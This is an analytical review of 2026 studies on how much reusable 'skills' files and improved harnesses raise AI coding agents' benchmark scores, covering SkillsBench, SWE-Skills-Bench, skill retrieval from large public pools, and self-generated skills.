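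Li and colleagues compared the agents' logs on these tasks and found three recurring problems. In an adaptive cruise control task, the skill recommended a heavy optimization method when a simpler one would have produced a valid answer. In the exam task, a generic recipe displaced a better approach that the model used without the skill. In the Suricata task, the skill committed the agent to a framework that it could not debug. Each skill described one correct procedure without explaining when to avoid it or what to do if it failed.

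Tasks that came with more material gained less. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. These are comparisons between different tasks, though, so the amount of material may not be the cause.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the extra text in the context rather than from the procedures it describes, but they did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate, which suggests that extra text alone is not enough to raise it, but those runs had other problems.

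### How the selection of tasks and skills raises the average

Li and colleagues rejected any task that showed no measurable difference between runs with and without skills. Their review guidelines also exclude tasks that an agent can solve without procedural guidance. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to compare skills, since a task on which skills make no difference can't show which skill is better, but it raises the average measured benefit. Suppose that skills add 20 points on half of all real tasks and nothing on the other half. The true average benefit is 10 points, but the average on a benchmark that discards the second half would be 20.

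It is unclear how much this raised the SkillsBench figure. Submissions could also fail because the reference solution did not work, the data was artificial or a language model had written the instructions, so skills were not necessarily useless on all 313 rejected tasks.

The skills were also better than most of what people can download. Li and colleagues scored public skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and use of examples, and the average was 6.2. The benchmark's skills came from the top quarter, with scores of at least 9, and averaged 10.1. Vague or incomplete skills would probably help less, but SkillsBench includes no runs with them. Someone had also matched each skill to its task in advance. Li and colleagues call this combination an optimistic scenario and recommend further tests with lower-quality skills and automatic selection.

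As a safeguard in the opposite direction, automated checks rejected skills that contained file names, constants or expected outputs from the task, so that no skill could contain the answer. Other researchers dispute how well these checks worked.

The 16.6 points are therefore a reasonable estimate of what a good skill adds on a relevant task, but they probably overstate what a typical public skill adds on a typical task.

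### Public skills on ordinary software work

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Skills-Bench* by starting from skills instead of tasks. They picked 98 public software engineering skills from the rankings of a skill marketplace and matched each with a GitHub repository. A language model then read each skill and wrote ten tasks for its repository that the skill should help with, along with automatic tests. The researchers kept the tasks on which the skill made no difference.

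The experiment tested GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 in Codex, and Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. A command loaded the skill's full text at the start, so the agents did not have to notice the skill themselves. The experiment produced 3,920 comparisons, each between one run with the skill and one without.

Agents passed 76.6% of the tests without skills and 76.9% with them. The change was below one point for all four pairs. In 69% of the comparisons, the score was the same with and without the skill. By Han and colleagues' statistical test, four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect.

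Some of the six may be false positives. The test flags a skill when chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time, so up to about five of the 98 skills could be flagged without having any effect. But ten tasks per skill is a small sample, so the test could easily miss a modest benefit. Han and colleagues caution that a skill with no detectable effect may still have one.

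Two of the results are too large and consistent to dismiss. A skill for Viper, a library for managing settings in Go programs, raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents with the skill used the library in all 40 runs. Agents without the skill used it in 20 and otherwise wrote their own code for loading settings, which often failed the tests. A skill on asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score from 83.2% to 66.2%, with a similar loss for all four pairs.

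Han and colleagues traced one kind of harm in detail. One task required four workflow files in a folder called ci. The skill included a template for nearly the same kind of file, but with a different folder in its first line. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the template, folder included, and failed 14 of the 16 tests. Without the skill it had passed all 16. Across the experiment, 118 comparisons showed a loss of 50 points or more with the skill. In 39 of them, the agent with the skill had left out a file or put it in the wrong place, which was never the problem in the matching runs without the skill.

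The effect of a skill also varied with the agent. When Kimi K2.6 ran in Codex and in Claude Code, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. A skill for a testing tool called Vitest added 41 points for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, because it prompted the model to install the tool and run the tests. The other three model-harness pairs nearly always did that without the skill, and it had no consistent benefit for them. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each figure comes from single runs.

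Li and colleagues found that skills added 16.6 points, while Han and colleagues found almost no gain. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since skills added 20.6 points for Kimi K2.6 and 11.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini on SkillsBench, though in a different harness. Trouble finding the skill doesn't explain it either, because the harness loaded the skill every time.

The selection of tasks and skills is a more likely cause. Han and colleagues kept the tasks that SkillsBench would have rejected, and chose skills by marketplace ranking rather than by quality score. Models also already know software engineering well, and it was among the domains that gained least on SkillsBench. Each task in the newer study came with a detailed specification, including the files to change and the criteria for success, so the agent needed less guidance from a skill.

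Scoring also affects the measured gains. SkillsBench counts a task as passed only if every check succeeds, while Han and colleagues report the share of checks passed. A skill that fixes the last failing check therefore turns a failure into a pass on SkillsBench but adds only a few points in their study. The agents there also started at 76.6%, which left less room to improve. But these factors can't explain everything, because in 1,398 comparisons the agent failed exactly the same tests with the skill as without it.

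The software study's tasks should have favored skills. The model that wrote them had read the skill first, so every task was about something the skill claimed to cover. Everyday programming requests would match a given skill less closely. However, the tests may be unreliable, because a language model also wrote them and Han and colleagues have not yet checked them by hand.

### Searching a pool of 34,198 skills

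Both of these experiments gave the agent the skill, but most users of a public registry have to find one first. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain is lost in that search. The study used 84 tasks from an earlier edition of SkillsBench and a pool of 34,198 public skills. The skills came from two online directories, and all had licences that allow reuse.

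Liu and colleagues tested the agent under five increasingly hard conditions. In the first, the agent had the skills that SkillsBench supplies for the task and was told to load them all. In the second, it had the same skills but could decide whether to open them, as in SkillsBench. In the third, the researchers added similar-looking skills from the pool until the agent had five to choose from. In the fourth, the agent received no skills and had to search the whole pool, which included the suitable ones, and select five. In the fifth, the researchers removed the suitable skills from the pool, so the agent could find only skills that nobody had chosen for the task.

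The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Gains are relative to the model's 35.4% score without skills.

| Setting | Pass rate | Gain | Share of the first gain left | Share of the previous gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable skills, agent told to load them | 55.4% | 20.0 pp | 100% | |
| Suitable skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 15.8 pp | 79% | 79% |
| Suitable skills among similar ones | 43.5% | 8.1 pp | 41% | 51% |
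| Agent searches pool, suitable skills included | 40.1% | 4.7 pp | 24% | 58% |
| Agent searches pool, suitable skills removed | 38.4% | 3.0 pp | 15% | 64% |

The largest single loss, 7.7 points, came when the only change was adding a few skills on related subjects to the folder with the suitable ones. The agent did not yet have to search for skills. Claude opened all the suitable skills in 49% of its runs when it had only those, but in 31% when it had to pick them out. The names and descriptions were often not enough to tell the right skill from a similar but unsuitable one.

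Having to search for skills lowered performance by another 3.4 points. In the best of several search methods Liu and colleagues tried, the agent wrote its own queries, looked at the results and searched again, using both keywords and similarity of meaning. This method placed 65.5% of the suitable skills among its first five results, compared with 47% for a single search using the task description.

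Once the suitable skills were gone, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of its runs. The remaining gain of 3.0 points is about eight of the 252 runs in each setting. With that many runs, a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a gain this small could be luck. The decline over the whole sequence is much too large to be luck.

In the last setting, two weaker models did worse with skills than without them. Kimi K2.5 fell from 21.8% to 19.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B from 20.5% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more easily misled by irrelevant skills. Consistent with this, Kimi opened skills in 38% of its runs and Qwen in 55%, far more often than Claude. But the losses are only about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen, which is weak evidence of harm, so it is safer to say that the gain from skills disappeared.

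Kimi and Qwen handled the search better than Claude. With suitable skills in its folder, Kimi scored 38.9%, a gain of 17.1 points. When it had to find those skills in the pool, it kept 11.7 of those points, or 68% of the gain. Qwen kept 56%, and Claude only 30%. When searching the full pool, Kimi and Qwen opened skills in about two-thirds of their runs and Claude in 44%, so Claude missed some skills that would have helped. The weaker models' results depended on whether the pool contained a suitable skill.

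Liu and colleagues also tried to recover the lost gain by having the agent rewrite the skills it found. The agent first attempted the task with the five skills, noted what had helped, and combined the useful parts into new skills. When the pool included the suitable skills, a fresh attempt with the new ones raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, most of the way back to 51.2%. However, this method requires the agent to do much of the task twice, and the baseline without skills got no practice attempt. Kimi's rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% with the same method.

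With the suitable skills removed from the pool, rewriting skills did not help Claude (37.9% against 38.4%) and added only two to three points for the other models. Rewriting could concentrate useful information already in the skills but seldom supplied what was missing. Retrieved skills also modestly helped Claude outside SkillsBench, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general agent benchmark that has no skills of its own.

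### A filtered pool with a trained search system

A better pool of skills and a better search system might keep more of the gain. In SkillCorpus (July 2026), Wang and colleagues tried to provide both. They started with about 821,000 skill files and kept 96,401 after removing broken files, copies, unsafe skills and those without a suitable licence.

They then trained two small models on these skills, one to find candidates for a task and one to rank them. A larger language model reads the full text of the top candidates and passes on at most two, or none if nothing fits. The agent in Liu's experiment had to choose among five skills by their descriptions, whereas here a model that has read the skills chooses before the agent starts.

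Wang and colleagues tested the system on SkillsBench and two other benchmarks. GDPVal has 220 tasks from professions such as law, finance and design, and QwenClawBench has 100 tasks modeled on what real users ask of agents. The SkillsBench score is the share of tasks passed. The other two scores are average marks out of 100, given by a language model in GDPVal and by a mix of automatic checks and a language model in QwenClawBench. They ran each benchmark three times for every combination of two open-source harnesses, OpenClaw and Raven, and two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model.

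| Harness and model | SkillsBench | GDPVal | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Qwen3.5-27B | 8.8 → 13.0 | 81.2 → 83.1 | 65.2 → 66.7 |
| OpenClaw, Qwen3.5-397B | 11.1 → 16.9 | 82.2 → 84.0 | 65.7 → 67.0 |
| Raven, Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0 → 16.5 | 82.6 → 83.8 | 66.9 → 70.8 |
| Raven, Qwen3.5-397B | 9.2 → 22.6 | 84.0 → 85.2 | 68.8 → 73.2 |
| Average gain | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Every score went up, and each average gain is at least three times its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance), so the overall effect is probably real. But many of the individual gains on GDPVal and QwenClawBench are too small to distinguish from noise in the grading.

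The gains on the last two benchmarks are much smaller than on SkillsBench, but those benchmarks also left less room for improvement. On all three, the average gain was about 8% of the distance between the starting score and 100. This comparison is rough, because a mark of 82 for a piece of legal writing is not the same as passing 82% of tasks. Still, the system seems to help even on benchmarks that were not designed around skills.

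To check whether skills matter mainly for weak models, as the low starting scores might suggest, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on SkillsBench in OpenClaw. Its pass rate rose from 39.1% (34 tasks) to 47.1% (41 tasks). A seven-task gain in a single run is uncertain, but it is similar to the average gain for the Qwen models.

Li and colleagues also tested Opus 4.7, using skills that people had chosen for each task, and it gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. If these figures are comparable, the pool and the search system delivered between 44% and 72% of the gain from hand-picked skills. This estimate is rough because the harnesses differ, but the share is clearly larger than the 19% of its SkillsBench-style gain that Claude Opus 4.6 kept in Liu's hardest setting.

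Better filtering and search probably explain part of that difference. Wang and colleagues tested each on the strongest pair, Raven with the larger Qwen model, whose pass rate was 9.2% without skills and 22.6% with the full system. The rate dropped to 13.8% when they replaced their trained search models with standard ones, and to 14.9% when they kept the trained models but searched all 821,000 original files. These were single runs that differ by a few tasks, so they can't show whether filtering or search matters more. The second result does suggest that an unfiltered pool can still help somewhat if the search is good.

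The other possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues' search system may sometimes have found the very skills that people had chosen for the task. Some of the skills in SkillsBench come from public repositories, as does the corpus, and Wang and colleagues did not check the corpus for skills that fit the benchmark tasks too closely. Liu and colleagues made sure that the suitable skills were absent from the pool in their last setting. If Wang's system did find the chosen skills, the fairer comparison is with Liu's fourth setting, where Claude kept 30% of its gain.

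The harness also made a large difference. OpenClaw and Raven received identical skills for each task, and the larger Qwen model gained 5.8 points on SkillsBench in OpenClaw and 13.4 in Raven. From the logs, it appears that the agent in OpenClaw often wrote a script and stopped without running it, while the one in Raven ran its script, looked at the errors and corrected them. On GDPVal, where the agent hands in documents instead of working code, the gains were about the same in both harnesses.

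Skills also helped more on tasks that the pool covered well. Wang and colleagues grouped the SkillsBench tasks by how closely the best skill found matched the task, as scored by the ranking model. Skills added an average of 2.2 points in the group with the poorest matches and 25.1 in the group with the closest. The tasks with good matches were not easier to begin with, so difficulty does not explain the pattern. For the strongest pair, the gains in mathematics and finance were close to zero because the corpus held few relevant skills. Wang and colleagues regard this as a shortage of skills that better search cannot fix.

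## How do skills and scaffolds compare on the same tasks?

SkillsBench allows a direct comparison because Li and colleagues ran three of its models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, in two harnesses each. One was OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with many companies' models, and the other was the harness made by the model's developer. Each model attempted the same 87 tasks in both harnesses, with and without suitable skills.

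| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 pp |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 pp |

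Without skills, changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's pass rate by 4.7 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.2 and Opus 4.7's by 0.9. Adding skills raised pass rates by 11.1 to 24.8 points across the six model-harness pairs, so the smallest gain from skills was more than twice the largest harness effect. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the three harness effects could all be chance, but chance would rarely produce gains as large as those from skills.

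The table compares the full value of having a skill with the difference between two good harnesses, so it doesn't show that skills matter more than scaffolds in general. Both harnesses in each pair are mature programs that can run commands, edit files and keep track of a long job, while a bare model can't open a file and would fail nearly every task. The equivalent test for skills would be to swap one good skill for another, which SkillsBench did not do.

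The choice of tasks also favors skills. The maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, but had no such rule for harnesses. If they had also rejected every task on which two harnesses did equally well, the harness effects would be larger. On ARC-AGI-3, where one of the two harnesses was minimal, the choice of harness changed the score by at least 36 points.

The effect of skills on the cost of a run varied by model. GPT-5.5 cost about the same per run with skills as without ($1.67 against $1.73 in OpenHands, and $2.99 against $3.08 in Codex), while moving it from OpenHands to Codex raised the cost by almost 80%. In OpenHands, skills more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost per run, from $0.84 to $1.88, but lowered Opus 4.7's from $10.99 to $6.37.

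### Why the two gains do not add up

For Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, changing the harness and adding skills together raised the pass rate by more than the sum of the two separate gains. Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of its runs in OpenHands without skills. Moving it to Claude Code added 0.9 points and giving it skills added 11.1, so doing both would have produced about 54.1% if the effects were independent, but it passed 61.2%. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have reached 55.0% in Gemini CLI with skills and got 60.8%, and GPT-5.5 would have reached 62.6% in Codex with skills and got 66.5%.

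Adding skills widened the gap between harnesses for two of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap grew from 2.2 points without skills to 8.0 with them, and Opus 4.7's grew from 0.9 to 8.1. GPT-5.5's gap shrank from 4.7 to 0.8 because Codex started behind and gained more from them. The testing company Vals AI later reran Li and colleagues' benchmark and also found a near tie for GPT-5.5 with skills, at 62.6% in Codex and 62.2% in OpenHands.

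All three models gained more from the same skills in their own developer's harness, by 3.9, 5.8 and 7.1 points. Each figure is calculated from four pass rates, so its margin of error could be as large as 12 points, and none would be convincing by itself. Their agreement is also weak evidence, because three differences would all have the same sign by chance one time in four.

The agents' logs make the interaction more believable, although the explanation seems to differ between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened at least one of the task's skills in 90% of its runs in Gemini CLI, but in only 54% in OpenHands. When it opened a skill, it passed about as often in either harness (63.0% in Gemini CLI and 68.7% in OpenHands). For this model, most of the difference between harnesses seems to come from whether the agent opened a skill. This is uncertain because the runs in which it opened a skill may have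 been on different tasks from the runs in which it didn't.

Opus 4.7 shows the reverse. It opened skills slightly less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands (68% against 74%), but passed more often when it did (63.9% against 54.7%). The difference must come mostly from what happened after the skill entered the context. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 used about 50% more tokens with skills available than without them. In OpenHands, its token use fell by more than a third with skills, and its average time per task dropped from 10.0 to 6.5 minutes. Possibly, it used the skill as a shortcut in OpenHands and finished early, but went on to check and correct its work in Claude Code. Li and colleagues did not test this, and their token counts for Claude Code are approximate.

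A single instruction can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that telling the agent to load every suitable skill helped Claude Opus 4.6, and it helped Qwen3.5-397B even more, raising its pass rate from 31.6% to 41.2%. Kimi K2.5, which already opened skills in 86% of its runs, did not improve (38.9% without the instruction and 38.5% with it). Such an instruction is part of the scaffold, but it would not help an agent without skills.

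In SkillCorpus, Wang and colleagues gave the same skills to two harnesses, Raven and OpenClaw. On SkillsBench, Raven with the larger Qwen model was 1.9 points behind OpenClaw without skills and 5.7 points ahead with them, and its lead with the smaller Qwen model grew from 1.2 points to 3.5. On QwenClawBench, skills roughly doubled Raven's lead for both models. Raven's lead shrank only on GDPVal, where running scripts matters less; it was small without skills and slightly smaller with them.

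Separate estimates of the gains from scaffolds and skills can't be added together. An experiment that compares scaffolds without skills misses any gain from a scaffold helping the agent find and use skills. The gain from a skill also depends on the scaffold it was measured in, and may grow as scaffolds improve.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark without skills of its own

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a better test of what public skills add to ordinary work. Its 89 tasks, in areas such as system administration, file handling and programming, require an agent to work through a command line. The tasks were not chosen for how much skills help with them, and none comes with a skill. Liu and colleagues had agents search their pool of public skills for each task. Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% of its runs without skills, 61.4% with the skills it found, and 65.5% after it rewrote those skills, a step called refinement.

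As on SkillsBench, the agent practises on the task with the skills it found, rewrites them and starts afresh. It has no access to the test script during practice, so it must judge for itself whether its solution is right. In the rewrite, it combines the useful parts of the skills, corrects advice that misled it and adds what it had to figure out alone.

One task involved splitting a neural network across several processors. The agent found one skill on dividing the network's weights and another on writing custom functions for training. It opened only the first, and its program failed with more than one processor. During refinement it combined the two skills into one, and the program it then wrote passed every test.

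Liu and colleagues also tried revising skills without showing the agent the task. For each skill, the agent invents sample requests, attempts them with and without the skill, and revises the skill's text based on the results. A registry's maintainers could do this once for all their users. With these revised skills, Opus 4.6 scored 63.3%, about halfway between its scores with unedited skills and with skills rewritten for the task.

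Refinement helped all three models on Terminal-Bench but did little on SkillsBench once the suitable skills were removed from the pool. The quality of the skills the search found may explain the difference. GPT-5.4 rated how well the skills found for each task covered what the task needed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 4 on Terminal-Bench and between 3.3 and 3.5 on SkillsBench without the suitable skills.

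The public skills as downloaded added 3.7 of the 7.8 points that Opus 4.6 gained. Those 3.7 points amount to about ten more passes in 267 runs and could be luck. The other 4.1 points came after the agent had practised on the task and written notes for itself. This resembles scaffolding, since a programmer could build a practice attempt into a harness without skills. Liu and colleagues did not test an agent that practised without skills, so it is unclear how much of the 4.1 points depends on the skills.

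### How far the harness alone moves scores on Terminal-Bench

In 2026, several groups published methods for improving a harness automatically without changing the model's weights. A program runs the agent on a set of tasks, examines its failures, changes the prompts or tools, and keeps the changes that help. *Self-Harness* (2026) applied such a method to three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows its results beside those from skills.

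| What changed | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added skills from the public pool | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 3.7 pp |
| Added skills from the public pool | Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 4.0 pp |
| Added skills from the public pool | Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 44.2% | −0.5 pp |
| Added skills and rewrote them for the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 65.5% | 7.8 pp |
| Added skills and rewrote them for the task | Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 56.2% | 9.6 pp |
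| Added skills and rewrote them for the task | Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 49.1% | 4.4 pp |
| Improved the harness automatically | MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% | 53.9% | 11.7 pp |
| Improved the harness automatically | GLM-5 | 46.1% | 57.0% | 10.9 pp |
| Improved the harness automatically | Qwen3.5-35B | 18.0% | 36.7% | 18.7 pp |

On Terminal-Bench, improving the harness raised scores more than adding skills did. However, the models and their starting points differed, and a weak model in a basic harness has the most to gain. The harness method also had an advantage because the harness was improved using tasks from the benchmark, while the people who wrote the public skills had no particular reason to design them for it.

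*Self-Harness* partly answers this objection by setting some tasks aside and scoring them separately. Every model gained at least 14 points on those tasks, so the changes did more than fit the practice tasks. But the published percentages suggest that only about 21 tasks were set aside, and tasks from the same benchmark resemble one another. The gain from one method can also depend heavily on the test. GLM-5 gained 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench, 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), and 40.6 on AppWorld (tasks in simulated everyday apps).

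Other methods produced gains of a similar size, which are open to similar doubts. *AutoSaddler* (2026) raised an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.6% to 73.7% after only 31 task runs. That score comes from the development set, the tasks used to guide the changes. The percentages would fit a set of 19 tasks, in which case the agent solved four more tasks than before. *HarnessPro* (2026) averaged 80.8% on Terminal-Bench 2 over three runs, scoring 4.5 points higher than an earlier automatic method, and cost about a third less. Public work on harnesses is evidently still producing gains, and people are still adding skills to registries.

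Gains from a better harness are smaller when the starting harness is already good. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so GPT-5.5's 5.2-point difference is probably real, but Claude Fable 5's 2.7-point difference may not be. Both differences are close to the 3.7 points that Opus 4.6 gained on version 2.0 from skills that nobody had rewritten.

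*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) found no gain from modifying the harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on version 2.1. The model already passed 70.8% of the tasks in Terminus 2. An automatic search tried ten modified harnesses. The best also scored 70.8%, and the others scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. *Task-CoEvolve* concludes that stronger models need less scaffolding and that no room for improvement was left. Ten attempts are too few to establish this, because the model still failed 29% of the tasks, and the leaderboard suggests that GPT-5.5, an even stronger model, gained from a better harness.

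Leaderboards can't show exactly how much of a score comes from the harness, because submitters choose which model to put in which harness and how much to tune it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, analysed the public submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same model's scores varied widely between harnesses, but within one harness a newer model generation often raised the score by more than 10%. The survey concludes that the harness alone does not explain the results.

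### Can skill gains be expressed as training compute?

Estimating a compute-equivalent gain for skills would put them on the same scale as the prompts and scaffolds that Davidson and colleagues measured. Their method requires cases in which a weaker model with help beats a stronger one without it, and SkillsBench has many of these. In OpenHands, for example, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% of its runs with skills, while GPT-5.5 passed 51.5% without them.

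The next step would be to divide GPT-5.5's training compute by GLM 5.1's, but OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-5.5. Outside estimates would not solve the problem, because the method works best within one family of models, such as PaLM. GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.5 come from different companies with different data and training methods, so the ratio would include the effects of those differences in the estimated gain from skills.

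Comparing models from the same company avoids that problem but creates another when the larger model scores no higher than the smaller one. Without skills, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 27.5% and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 26.9%, so the additional compute didn't improve results on these tasks. With skills, V4 Flash scored 44.7%, and the method would credit skills with the whole difference in compute between the two models. That large compute-equivalent gain would be very weak evidence of how much the skills help. Fine-tuned Minerva's figures were implausibly large for the same reason.

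The comparison is also limited by the best score without skills, which was GPT-5.5's 51.5% in OpenHands. Ten of the 18 model-harness pairs exceeded that score once they had skills, so for them the comparison can show only that their gain took them beyond every model tested without skills. The problem is worse for individual tasks. On four of the ten tasks that improved most, including the one about hedge funds' filings, no model passed any of its runs without skills, so there is no unaided model to compare with the success rates of 56% to 82% that models reached with skills.

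It is simpler to compare a model with its successor, which requires no compute figures. In OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 passed 18.1% of its runs without skills and 34.9% with them, while the newer MiniMax M3 passed 29.7% without skills. Skills therefore raised the pass rate more than a new version of the model did. The same holds for Claude Opus 4.7, which gained 11.1 points from skills, while its successor, Opus 4.8, scored only 3.6 points higher than Opus 4.7 when neither used skills.

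Comparisons like these can show whether a model already on the market could, with skills, do what its developer expected only from the next one, which matters for safety. They don't measure how big the step between versions is, because one company's new version may be a minor update and another's may involve ten times the compute. The results therefore can't go into a formula like Lifland and colleagues', which multiplies gains measured in compute. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the successor can use skills as well, and MiniMax M3 reached 53.0% with them.

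A gain from skills could also be measured as the number of months before some model did as well without them. Months are easy to understand and release dates are well known, but this measure needs scores to rise steadily over time, and on SkillsBench they rise unevenly. In Vals AI's runs, all with skills and in OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1%, well below the older GPT-5.5 at 62.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the top score, 69.8%, and cost nine cents per task, against more than four dollars for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM 5.1 with skills scored higher than every unaided model in the test, so its gain in months would again have no upper limit.

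Scores also vary with who runs the test. Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 in OpenHands with skills at 67.3%, and Vals AI measured it at 62.2%. For Opus 4.8, Li and colleagues reported 54.1% and Vals AI reported 59.2%. The gap between the two models is therefore 13 points in one set of results and 3 in the other. Scoring rules can differ too. BenchFlow, which maintains SkillsBench, leaves runs that timed out off its current leaderboard, while Li and colleagues counted such a run as a failure if they had no valid run to replace it. Because measurements of the same model vary by five points, a 3.6-point difference between two versions of a model is too small to serve as a unit.

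## Do skills add knowledge that the model lacked?

A skill can raise a model's pass rate by telling it something it didn't know, or by getting it to use something it did know. Comparing scores with and without the skill doesn't show which of these happened. Studies of prompting and scaffolding mostly measured how much existing ability better instructions can draw out. If skills supply new knowledge, those studies are a poor guide to the effect of skills.

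### Missing facts, saved work and reminders

Some skills contain facts that the model can't have learned in training. The firm with the expenses workbook keeps its cost codes on its own server, so no model knows that team lunches go under 4425. A model also can't have learned about changes to a software library's commands that were made after its training ended.

Other skills save the model work by giving it a procedure it could have figured out itself. One SkillsBench task asks the agent to create Excel pivot tables, which summarise a large table by category, from population and income data. Without a skill, agents loaded the data correctly but rarely got further. In Codex, for example, the agent rearranged the data by hand and never used the pivot-table functions of openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. Li and colleagues report that a skill containing the steps raised the pass rate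 from 1.9% to 40.7%. The library is public, so an agent with enough time could have found the functions itself.

A skill can also prompt a model to do something it can already do. The Vitest skill that Han and colleagues tested reminded GPT-5.4-mini to run its tests, which the other agents nearly always did anyway. The same instruction can give one model new information, save another time and be useless to a third.

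Reminding a model to run its tests is much like prompting it to reason step by step. Both draw out an ability the model already has. A skill that saves the model work is closer to scaffolding, which can also set a fixed order of steps or give the model more attempts at a solution. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), a re-analysis of an earlier experiment, proposes that written procedures add less when an agent's tools give it quick and exact feedback, because the agent can then correct its own mistakes. This hypothesis has not been tested directly, but it fits the idea that many procedures only save work.

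The strongest argument for treating skills as a separate source of capability is that they can supply facts the model lacks, which better wording can't do. However, pasting the same facts into a prompt works as well, and a web-search tool can also supply missing facts. The survey by Davidson and colleagues already includes such a tool, the search engine that Toolformer can call. A skill differs in that somebody has already found the relevant facts and written them down for an agent to use.

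Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a post about its tool for writing skills, distinguishes "capability uplift" skills from "encoded preference" skills. Capability uplift skills, such as Anthropic's own skills for creating documents, help Claude do something that it can't do, or can't do consistently, without them. Encoded preference skills cover work in which Claude can already do each step but a team wants the steps done its own way, such as checking non-disclosure agreements against set criteria.

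These categories don't correspond to what the model knows. "Can't do consistently" includes abilities that the model has but uses unreliably, which a reminder might fix. A preference skill may contain many facts the model lacks, since no model could have learned a particular team's criteria.

Firms have little reason to publish their private rules, which are of little use to outsiders. Public skills are more likely to contain recent software changes, details from obscure publications, or know-how that experts choose to share. According to Anthropic, most skill authors are experts in their subject, not engineers. Some of what they write may be new to models until later ones learn it in training.

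### Skills that the model writes for itself

If a good skill only restates knowledge the model already has, the model should be able to write the skill itself. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their model-harness pairs, using two separate sessions for each task.

In the first session, a fresh agent received the task without its curated skills and with only Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing other skills. It was told to study the task and write one or more skills for that type of work, but not to solve the task directly. In the second session, another fresh agent attempted the task with the new skills in its folder, without seeing any of the first agent's reasoning.

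| Harness and model | Without skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1 pp) | 61.2% (+18.2 pp) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3 pp) | 66.5% (+19.7 pp) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5 pp) | 60.8% (+24.8 pp) |

Self-generated skills lowered the scores, so something in the procedure itself did harm. If the only problem had been that the models lacked the knowledge in the curated skills and could not write it down, their own skills should have had no effect.

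Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the logs of a few runs chosen for their extreme gaps between conditions. In ten of the twelve runs they checked in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the new skills, so the text of those skills can't have affected the results. But this doesn't explain the lower scores, because an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one without any. The cause could be skills that agents did read in runs the team didn't check, or some other difference between the two batches of runs. Missing runs explain little of the drop, because the self-generated condition lacked only three of 261 runs for Claude Code and Codex and eight for Gemini CLI, which could lower scores by at most about one and three points, respectively.

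In Claude Code, both sessions ran in the same sandbox, and the agent sometimes wrote skills instead of solving the task. When asked to convert a 3D model to another file format, the first agent produced a correct conversion, saved it in a temporary folder as a test, and was still writing the skill when the run ended. Claude Code passed this task both without skills and with curated ones.

Some self-generated skills were also wrong. For a task that required the mass of a scanned object, the skill included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script that multiplied accordingly. The second agent ran the script and gave a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. However, the maintainers changed the test ten days later to also accept the millimetre reading, so the error depended partly on how the data was interpreted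 in the original test.

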